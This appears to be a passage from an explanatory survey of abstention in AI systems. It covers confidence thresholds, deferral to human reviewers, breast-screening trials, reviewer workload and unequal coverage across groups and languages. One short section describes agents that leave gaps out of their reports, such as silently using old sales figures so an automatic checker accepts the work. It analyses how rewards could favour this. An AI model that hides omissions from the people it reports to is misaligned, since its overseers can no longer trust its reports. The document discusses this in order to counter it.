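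The tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL made fewer errors than the original model did with a threshold for abstaining, but it was no better than a threshold on semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, compared with 84.6% for the semantic entropy threshold and 59.5% for a threshold on token probability. TruthRL's advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers, which reinforcement learning can also produce without any reward for abstaining.

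Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models for accuracy alone, fitted a classifier to their internal activations and set a threshold on its score. R-Tuning trains models to abstain using examples labelled "I don't know", and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table gives each method's average error rate on the questions it answered, and all methods in a row have the same coverage.

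| Trained method | Its own error rate | Threshold on the original model | Accuracy training, then threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The simple recipe clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO. It did about as well as TruthRL, with fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of the TruthRL reward. Its average advantage of 1.5 points over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points.

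The better argument for the threshold is that an operator can change it at any time. Changing a trained model's coverage requires retraining, and even that may not work. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, its coverage varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

Terven and colleagues describe one possible cause. Training compares several responses to the same question and adjusts the model according to how far each reward is above or below the average. In their scoring, a right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one −τ, where τ is the required confidence. If every response is an answer, τ lowers all the rewards equally and cancels out. The penalty for errors therefore affects training only when some responses abstain and others do not. A similar cancellation may be part of why Wu and colleagues' first method failed.

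Their own comparison also favours deciding outside the model whether to answer. They left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge its answers. On 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over required confidence levels of 65% and 85%, this selector reached 30.9% coverage with a 14.5% error rate among the answers, compared with 20.2% coverage and 23.0% errors for a calibrated P(True) score. None of four versions of reinforcement learning was consistently better than the others, and the best reached 27.6% coverage with 22.1% errors. Training the selector three times took 1.9 hours in total, while the 12 reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours.

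The selector did not transfer well to another dataset, NQ-Open, where it answered 9.5% of questions and got 43.0% of those wrong, scoring worse than if it had never answered. The grading was strict, requiring an exact match with a reference answer. In a review of 150 selected responses, 40 that the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades barely changed the result on trivia.

Both comparisons cover short factual questions and models far smaller than the leading ones. For such tasks, it is best to start by training for accuracy and setting the threshold for abstaining separately. The operator should refit the confidence score after training, because accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, while a refitted classifier still worked well.

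### Announcing the payoffs in the prompt

Most users of a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can tell it how mistakes will be scored. *I-CALM* uses a prompt that asks for the model's confidence, states the rewards for answering and abstaining, and encourages truthfulness. A prompt might offer 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 75%, the same threshold as with an error penalty of *L* = 3.

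Announcing the payoffs changes how often models abstain. Kalai and colleagues found that frontier models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain also improved abstention, with little increase in needless abstention, though they doubt that it improves the model's reasoning about uncertainty.

But a model that responds to a stated threshold may still miss it by a wide margin. Terven and colleagues told Qwen3-14B, without further training, to answer only when its confidence was above 65% or 85%. It answered 79.4% of the trivia questions on average and got 42.9% of those wrong. A prompt is an easy way to reduce guessing, but the operator still has to measure the resulting error rate on cases whose answers have been checked.

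### Agents that should ask, stop or report

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, can abstain in more ways than a chatbot. It can ask for missing information before it starts, stop before a doubtful action, or finish what it can and report the rest as undone. Asking early is usually safest, because an agent that stops halfway may leave files half changed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines whether agents abstain when they should.

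Coverage and error rates still apply if the operator counts tasks instead of answers. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks and reports 80 as complete, but 8 of those are missing a part and the agent did not say so. Its coverage is 80% and its selective error rate is 10%. When the agent honestly reports a task as unfinished, its coverage falls but its error count does not rise.

If an agent's report leaves out a problem that blocked part of the work, such as a missing file, the user has no reason to look for the gap, just as they have no reason to check a confident wrong answer.

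Rewards could encourage such omissions just as they encourage guessing. Suppose an agent must write a sales report without the latest figures, and earns 1 point if an automatic checker accepts the report. Reporting the gap earns nothing. Using last year's figures without saying so earns 0.2 points on average if the checker misses one substitution in five. A penalty of more than 0.25 points for each substitution caught would make reporting the gap the better choice. If the checker misses nine substitutions in ten, the penalty has to exceed 9 points, so rewarding honest reporting effectively depends on checks that can find what an agent left out.

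## Handing withheld cases to people

Abstention reduces harm only if something better happens to the withheld case. In the worked example with 1,000 cases, a system that answers only at 95% confidence or above withholds 400 answers, of which 150 would have been wrong and 250 right. If nobody reviews those cases, 400 people get no answer, including the 250 whom the system would have answered correctly. That may be acceptable for a chatbot whose users can look elsewhere, but a patient whose scan nobody reads gets no diagnosis.

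When a system withholds an answer, the operator can still ask the user for more information, try a second system or hand the case to a person. Asking is the obvious choice when the question lacks a detail that only the user knows, because a reviewer cannot supply it. Language models often answer such questions without asking. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that answered questions with a missing detail were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 27 of 471 such answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. A second system usually costs less than a person but may make the same errors as the first.

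### How much a reviewer can add

Suppose that reviewers get 5% of the referred cases wrong and spend five minutes on each.

| The system answers | Its errors | Cases referred | Reviewers' errors | Total errors | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 164 | 0 | 0 | 164 | 0 hours |
| 60% confidence and above | 94 | 100 | 5 | 99 | 8 hours |
| 80% and above | 54 | 200 | 10 | 64 | 17 hours |
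| 95% and above | 14 | 400 | 20 | 34 | 33 hours |
| 99% only | 4 | 600 | 30 | 34 | 50 hours |
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 83 hours |

Referral stops reducing errors once the reviewers are wrong as often as the system. Referring the 95% group takes 17 extra hours and doesn't reduce the number of errors, because the reviewers and the system each get 10 of its 200 cases wrong. Referring the 99% group as well would add 16 errors.

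The first hours of review prevent the most errors. Reviewing the 30% group prevents almost eight errors an hour, while reviewing the 80% group prevents fewer than two, or one every 33 minutes. That much time is reasonable for preventing a missed cancer but excessive for preventing a bad film recommendation.

A flat 5% error rate for reviewers is optimistic, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If reviewers got 20% of the referred cases wrong, answering at 95% and above would leave 94 errors, the same number as answering at 80% and above, but would take twice the review time. The operator therefore needs to check a sample of reviewers' decisions on referred cases against what later turned out to be true, because reviewers may err much more often on these cases than in their ordinary work.

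### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes account of the model's chance of being right but not the reviewer's. *Learning to defer* uses both. In the version that *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes, a policy chooses for each case *x* between the model's own prediction and an expert, who may be a person or another model. Consulting the expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee:

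$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}_{\text{model}}\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}_{\text{expert}}\mid x]>\text{fee}$$

If every error counts as a loss of 1, the left side is the model's chance of error minus the expert's. Suppose the 80% group contains two kinds of scan, with 100 of each. Experts get 2% of the first kind and 30% of the second wrong, while the model gets 20% of each wrong. Referring all 200 scans leaves 32 errors, and referring none leaves 40. Referring only the first kind leaves 22 and takes half the review time. No confidence threshold could pick out those 100 scans, because all 200 have the same confidence.

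The possible gain from handing cases to a reviewer depends on how often the model and the reviewer are wrong about the same case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used the task of deciding whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the AI model 97.2%. Taking the correct answer whenever either of them gave it would have raised accuracy to 99.4%.

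In medicine, too, clinicians and models are better at different cases. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring of the liver. A system that divided the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* reports 11% fewer false alarms in lung cancer screening, with 93% less work for clinicians and the same sensitivity (the share of real cancers found). The gains also held for clinicians whose decisions were not in the training data, which matters because hospital staff change.

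CoDoC, the best-known system of this kind, learns when to rely on an AI tool and when to defer to a clinician (Google DeepMind, 2023). It learns from the tool's confidence scores, clinicians' past opinions and the true diagnoses, so it does not need the images. On a large set of UK mammograms (breast X-rays), it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinical work by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial programs. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have brought a significant improvement. All these results come from recorded decisions, and Google DeepMind calls the medical settings hypothetical.

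Deferral is harder to learn when there are several reviewers to choose from. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that also having to learn which expert to trust seriously degrades the classifier's own predictions. Their method picks one reliable expert for each training case, based on the evidence so far, which makes the problem almost the same as learning with a single expert. Reviewers also change as they gain practice or get tired, so a policy fitted to last year's decisions may send cases to someone who is no longer the better judge. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

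### Breast screening in simulation and in practice

Breast screening provides the largest studies of referral. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram separately, and a discussion settles doubtful cases before the clinic recalls a woman for more tests.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed *decision referral*. The AI program gives each examination a score for suspicion of cancer. It classifies examinations that score below one threshold as normal and those that score above another as suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist. Leibig and colleagues simulated this on past examinations from Germany, including 82,851 from two sites whose data were not used to build the program.

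At those two sites, the program was worse than the average radiologist when it had to decide every case. Its sensitivity was 84.6%, against 87.2% for the radiologist, and its specificity (the share of healthy women it correctly cleared) was 91.3%, against 93.4%. When the program referred the cases it was unsure about to a radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's alone and specificity was 1.0 point higher, so a model that is worse overall can still be better on the cases it is sure about. The program correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations without a radiologist.

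The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident result from the program and decide the referred cases exactly as they had years earlier. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so it cannot show how many cancers both the program and the radiologists would miss. The program's maker, Vara, funded the work.

#### What happened in real clinics

Twelve German sites then began using a later version of Vara's program. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women screened with its help and 201,079 screened without it. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same (37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without). Radiologists chose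 for each examination whether to use the program, so the two groups might still differ in ways the adjustment missed.

In this study, the program never decided a case alone. It tagged 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group as "normal", but radiologists still read them, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for examinations without a classification. When a radiologist cleared an examination that the program had rated highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses in examinations they had first cleared.

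Among the 154,891 examinations with a "normal" tag, radiologists found 20 cancers. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving the tagged examinations unread, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was 15.0% lower. The program may have missed more than these 20 cancers, because a radiologist who sees a "normal" tag may look less carefully. Where oversight rules require a person to read every examination, the only saving is shorter reading time.

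Sweden's MASAI trial has the best design, because it assigned 105,934 women at random to screening with or without AI. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that the AI scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

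Detecting more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial is good evidence for using an AI score to decide which examinations need a second reader. It did not test letting AI handle the cases it is confident about on its own, because a radiologist still read every examination in the AI group.

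*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes two handoffs in Scotland, one carried out in the clinic and one simulated. In the clinic, among 10,889 women, the program flagged 1,345 whom the usual readers had cleared. Radiology staff reviewed these cases again, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Most of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. In the simulation, the program replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall, with a reported saving of up to 31% of readings.

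### When reviewers overrule a correct warning

A handoff can also fail because the reviewer rejects good advice. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's program on past mammograms from 45,602 British women. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs, as they would in a clinic, to settle the cases that needed arbitration. The table shows the share of cancers flagged and of healthy women cleared, before and after arbitration.

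| | Two readers, before | Two readers, after | One reader and AI, before | One reader and AI, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

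Before arbitration, the reader and the AI together flagged about a third of the cancers that would otherwise have been found months or years later. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. The readers overruled the program on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it.

The readers often had good reasons for dismissing the program's warnings. In 36 of the 84 cases with a known cancer location, the program had marked the wrong place, and many of the women had earlier images that the readers could use for comparison. But in 24 cases, the program had marked the cancer and nothing else. The same arbitration cleared thousands of healthy women, so following every AI warning would have been a poor alternative.

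The number of arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, while ordinary readings fell by half. Warren and colleagues count an arbitration as five readings and estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, so a plan based only on ordinary readings would overestimate the time saved.

### How a withheld answer affects the reviewer

Simulations of referral usually assume that people decide a withheld case just as they would if there were no AI. Two experiments show otherwise.

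Bondi and colleagues gave participants 80 wildlife photographs on which their model had deferred. For each photograph, participants learned that the model had deferred, what it predicted, both or neither. Telling people about the deferral while hiding the prediction significantly improved their accuracy. The predictions were a poor guide because the researchers had chosen photographs so that the model was right on only half, whereas it had been right on nine out of ten in the practice round. Reviewers of withheld cases often risk being misled in the same way, because they know the system's good overall record but see the cases where it is weakest.

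Clinicians reacted less favourably to a deferral notice in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to decide how to treat patients described on paper, all with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease), and a patient can have more than one at once. Each clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to do harm.

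Without AI, the clinicians' treatment decisions were right 62% of the time on the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong. Accuracy fell to 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians failed to treat conditions significantly more often than they did without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their clinical work. Every clinician in this group had confirmed beforehand that a deferral might hide either a positive or a negative prediction, so the explanation was not enough to prevent the undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for this condition.

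Clinicians may have read the notice as a sign that nothing was wrong, although the experiment did not test why they treated less. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change. The benefit may also be smaller in real use, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, while a real confidence score would let some through.

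### Whether showing uncertainty helps

An operator may prefer to show a doubtful answer with a warning instead of withholding it. This works only if the warning is informative and people use it well.

Hedges that models add unprompted are not very informative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. People tend to rely on answers that sound sure, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this concern beyond English.

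*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which people adjusted how much they relied on a model according to how confident it appeared. The paper concludes that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with a language model that displayed its uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, and the results suggest that it can do so without helping them spot errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer made people search the web and click on links less, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. Both this display and a single rating for the whole answer made people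 less confident in their final decisions.

These findings are compatible, since a reliable signal can help in one format and mislead in another. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people without statistical training may find a plain category such as "deferred" easier to interpret than a probability. An operator should test a display on its own users and measure whether their decisions improve, because users who trust the AI more or agree with it more often may simply be accepting more wrong answers.

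### What to give the reviewer

A reviewer needs the whole case and a specific reason for the handoff, such as a missing document or an unfamiliar type of scan. A reviewer who is told only "low confidence" doesn't know where to look. If a legal research assistant withholds an answer, for example, the lawyer should receive the question, the judgments the assistant retrieved and the citation it could not confirm.

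The system's tentative answer should stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. Vara's alerts work this way, and the German results suggest that a warning can still be useful at that point. The notice should also say that a withheld answer does not mean that nothing is wrong. A similar explanation did not prevent undertreatment in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. Adding how often earlier withheld cases needed treatment might help, but nobody has shown that it does, so the operator would have to check. Reviewers should also be able to ask for more information, because otherwise they would have to guess when a case is incomplete.

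### Queues and tired reviewers

Suppose the 1,000 cases arrive every day and the system refers 400 of them, but the staff have only 25 hours for review instead of the 33 they need. They can review 300 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 100 a day. After five days it holds 500 cases, or 42 hours of work.

Delays grow long before the staff reach their limit, because cases do not arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from arrival to decision is

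$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

where μ is the number of cases a reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. At five minutes per case, μ is 12. With nine arrivals an hour, a case takes 20 minutes on average. With 11 it takes an hour, and with 11.5 it takes two.

A long queue may also make reviewers less accurate. In the worked example, referring 400 cases instead of 200 reduces total errors from 64 to 34 if reviewers still get 5% wrong. If the heavier load raised their error rate to 12.5%, the total would return to 64, and the extra 17 hours of review would not reduce errors. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations assume no such effect. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a 60% rise in workload among academic radiologists from 2008 to 2020 and links the growing burden to burnout. This evidence does not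 show how many errors a longer queue will cause, so operators need to measure reviewers' accuracy on busy days as well as quiet ones.

The number of referred cases can also change without warning. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that the share of chest X-rays AI programs handled on their own ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, depending largely on whether the patients came from the general population or a higher-risk group. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites ran Google's breast screening program in the background, the cases differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration. A similar shift in live use could send reviewers more cases than they can handle, or almost none.

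An operator short of staff should first send reviewers the cases where they prevent the most errors per hour, which in the example are those in the 30% group. It also has to decide in advance what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. Letting the system answer would release the answers it was supposed to withhold, so a safer default is to tell the user that the case is still waiting and where else to get help.

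## Unequal coverage and the misuse of abstention

Long review queues affect some people more than others, because a threshold that sends a fifth of all cases to review may send most of one group's cases there.

### How one threshold can serve two groups

Suppose a system receives 800 cases from group A and 200 from group B, and answers only when its confidence is at least 90%.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
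| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors if the system answers everything | 80 of 800 (10%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |
| Coverage with the threshold | 640 of 800 (80%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 680 of 1,000 (68%) |
| Errors among the answers given | 32 of 640 (5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 44 of 680 (6.5%) |

The threshold halves the overall error rate, but four in five people in group B now have to wait for a reviewer, including 122 whom the system would have answered correctly. The few answers that group B still gets are wrong more often than before. This increase barely affects the overall error rate because 640 of the 680 answers go to group A, so an operator who sees only the totals would call the threshold a success.

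Coverage can also be unequal when few answers are wrong in any group. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial services that return a probability for every option. At a 90% confidence threshold, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna answered 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. When a user asked for the time, the model chose the right option in all three languages, but its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

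The selective error rate was at most 8.2% in every language on every service. Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of the difference in coverage. When a service got a request right in both English and another language, the English version still passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. A calibration check would not have revealed this problem in gpt-6-luna, because its expected calibration error (ECE) in every language was within 1.8 points of the English figure.

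*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if their confidence scores have the same distribution. Sometimes there is a good reason for the scores to differ. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict students' results in mathematics withheld 15% to 18% of predictions for younger year groups and 22% to 29% for older ones, most likely because older students get harder questions. The abstention rates for each gender were between 19% and 22%.

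### When abstention widens accuracy gaps

Raising a threshold usually lowers the average error rate, but it can raise the error rate for a particular group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) work out when this happens. They measure confidence upward from zero, where the system considers two options equally likely. An answer's margin is its confidence if the answer is right, and the negative of its confidence if the answer is wrong. A threshold of 1 therefore withholds every answer with a margin between −1 and +1.

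If a group's margins follow a symmetric, roughly bell-shaped curve, raising the threshold steadily lowers the group's error rate when the system is right on more than half of the group's cases, and steadily increases it when the system is right on fewer than half. The table shows three groups whose margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Error rate at full coverage | Coverage at a threshold of 1 | Error rate at that threshold |
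| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 16% | 52% | 4% |
| +0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| −0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |

In the last group, confident errors outnumber confident correct answers, so the threshold removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the errors. The first two groups both improve, but the gap between them widens from 24 to 27 points.

Jones and colleagues also compare real systems with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. To match or beat it for the group with the highest error rate, a real system must initially withhold answers for that group faster than for other people, by at least the ratio of their error rates. With error rates of 40% and 10%, it would have to withhold them at least four times as fast. Using abstention to narrow an accuracy gap therefore tends to reduce coverage for the worse-served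 group.

The study tested models on five datasets where models are known to rely on misleading clues. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be untreated. As coverage fell, the worst-served group's error rate sometimes rose and sometimes fell. It rose on photographs labelled by hair colour. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage cut the worst-served group's error rate from 35% to 25%, while the next-worst group's fell from 23% to 5%. The choice of datasets probably made these effects larger than usual.

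### Sixteen African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) is the most detailed study of abstention across languages. Its main results come from seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered 500 multiple-choice questions in English and in professional translations into 16 African languages (Amharic, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Sesotho, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu). Grimbly left out three models tuned for African languages because they did no better than guessing even in English.

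With token probability as the confidence score, the average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The models' confidence may be less informative in the African languages. The questions may also be harder for the models in those languages, which could lower the AUROC because confidence separates correct from incorrect answers poorly on hard questions in any language.

To separate the two explanations, Grimbly rated each question's difficulty by how many of 5,226 other models got the English version wrong. He sorted the questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, compared the languages within each group and averaged the results. The gap in AUROC shrank only from 0.22 to 0.19. With other ways of rating and weighting difficulty, 54% to 91% of the gap remained.

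The AUROCs were about the same when Grimbly used a different adjustment, keeping only the hardest English questions so that accuracy in English was as low as in the African languages. A researcher who reported only that comparison could conclude that there was no problem. However, the equal-difficulty comparison does not establish the cause either, because the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty.

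Grimbly calculated how many African-language questions each model could answer, taking the ones it was most confident about first, while keeping its error rate no higher than on the full set of English questions.

| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, African languages | Coverage at the English error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55% | 31% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 33% | 4% |
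| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 34% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 33% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 38% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 39% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 40% | 9% |

Overall coverage was 7.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 10.4%. Coverage was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most languages. Ranking the same answers perfectly would have raised coverage to 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from full coverage. The larger models have a stricter error limit because they make fewer errors in English. But Aya-Expanse could answer only 4% of the questions even though its limit allowed 45% of its answers to be wrong.

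Recalibrating each language separately cut the average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. Coverage did not change, because the correction kept the answers in the same order when ranked by confidence. Asking the models to state their confidence made calibration worse in the African languages, but not in English. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap at equal difficulty.

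These models are much weaker than today's leading systems, so the 7.6% is not an estimate for those systems. It may also be too high for these models in real use, because Grimbly used the same answers to choose each threshold and to measure coverage. Yao and colleagues found that newer commercial services still favour English, although most of the services' coverage rates in other languages are far above 7.6%.

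### Eye screening

Programs that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina give no result when the image is too poor. According to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, age, cataracts and pupil size affect whether a patient gets a usable image. Including patients who got no result significantly lowered the program's sensitivity and specificity, so a study that leaves them out overstates how well the program works for a clinic's whole population.

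A person can read some of the images that these programs reject. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such programs, cites a study in which the program rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%.

Better images can reduce unequal coverage. The program in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* gave a result for 95.8% of participants, with no significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex. Staff had to use drops to widen the pupil in 15.5% of eyes to get usable images.

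### Remedies and their costs

A separate threshold for each group helps most when the model ranks cases equally well in all groups but gives some groups higher scores than others. This seems to happen in some medical imaging models. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 117 chest X-ray models ranked images with a disease above images without it. It found no significant difference between race groups within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The paper attributes the differences in error rates to the shared threshold for calling an image positive, which a hospital can change without a new model.

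When ranking is weaker in one group, changing the threshold can only trade coverage for errors. The table shows the results of several remedies that Yao and colleagues tested.

| Remedy | Result | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A threshold per language, aiming for 5% errors | English coverage still 17 to 19 points above the average of the others; about half of the thresholds exceeded 5% on new requests | Marked requests in every language |
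| A certified threshold per language | With 300 marked requests per language, certification succeeded in 63%, 55% and 11% of attempts on the three services | 15,300 marked requests for 51 languages |
| Translation into English | Gap on requests answered correctly in both languages fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points at the 90% threshold; with a 5% error target, English coverage was still 7 to 14 points higher | One translation per request |
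| A classifier trained on all 51 languages | Gap of 1.8 points at the 90% threshold, but error rates of up to 13.9% | Training data in every language |

Conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each language brought average set coverage up to the 90% target in every language. But on gpt-6-luna, it widened the gap between languages in the share of requests with a single candidate answer, which the system can handle automatically. English's lead over the worst-served language grew from 30 to 51 percentage points, partly because the service rounded its probabilities.

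Jones and colleagues trained the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it performed worst on. The groups' accuracy at full coverage became much more similar, and abstention then reduced errors in every group. This is the best of these remedies where it is feasible, but it requires a group label for each training case, and these labels are often missing.

Equal coverage and equal error rates usually conflict, because both are possible only where the two groups' risk-coverage curves meet. In the two-group example, answering the most confident 68% of each group would give error rates of 5% for group A and about 26% for group B. If each group had to stay within a 10% error limit, the system could answer everyone in group A and nobody in group B. An operator has to choose between equal coverage and equal error rates, and should usually put the error limit first when a wrong answer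 does more harm than waiting for a human reviewer. The operator should then provide enough reviewers to keep waiting times short for the group with less coverage.

Group thresholds may also reduce human review while increasing missed cases in the group whose threshold changes. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* simulated letting a program clear low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist, using data from 99,489 Norwegian participants. With one cut-off for everyone, the program cleared 70.8% of examinations and missed 21 of 688 cancers. Raising the cut-off only for women with the densest breasts increased the share cleared to 72.1% and the missed cancers to 23, so both additional missed cancers were in that group.

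Unequal coverage can be unlawful even when nobody intends it. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a neutral threshold may be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act if it sends more people from a protected group into a slower or less consistent process. The operator would then have to show that the threshold is a proportionate way to reduce errors, and that less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibration or group thresholds, would not be enough. They prefer showing the uncertain prediction with a warning, because this keeps the person in the same process as everyone else. They admit that this may not improve decisions. In research they cite, most of lenders' decisions to overrule a model were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

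### Denying service and calling it uncertainty

An institution can also misuse abstention on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender labels their cases "uncertain" and puts them through long reviews or asks for extra documents until they give up. The paper shows that a model's owner can lower the model's confidence for chosen people while leaving its answers almost unchanged, so an audit of accuracy alone would find nothing wrong.

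False uncertainty shows up in calibration as underconfidence. For example, a model may give a group 60% confidence but be correct for 94% of its members. The audit therefore runs the model on reference cases with known outcomes and checks that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays within a published tolerance in every confidence bin. In a test on loan data where the targeted applicants made up 2.2% of cases, expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the gap in the affected bin was 11 percentage points.

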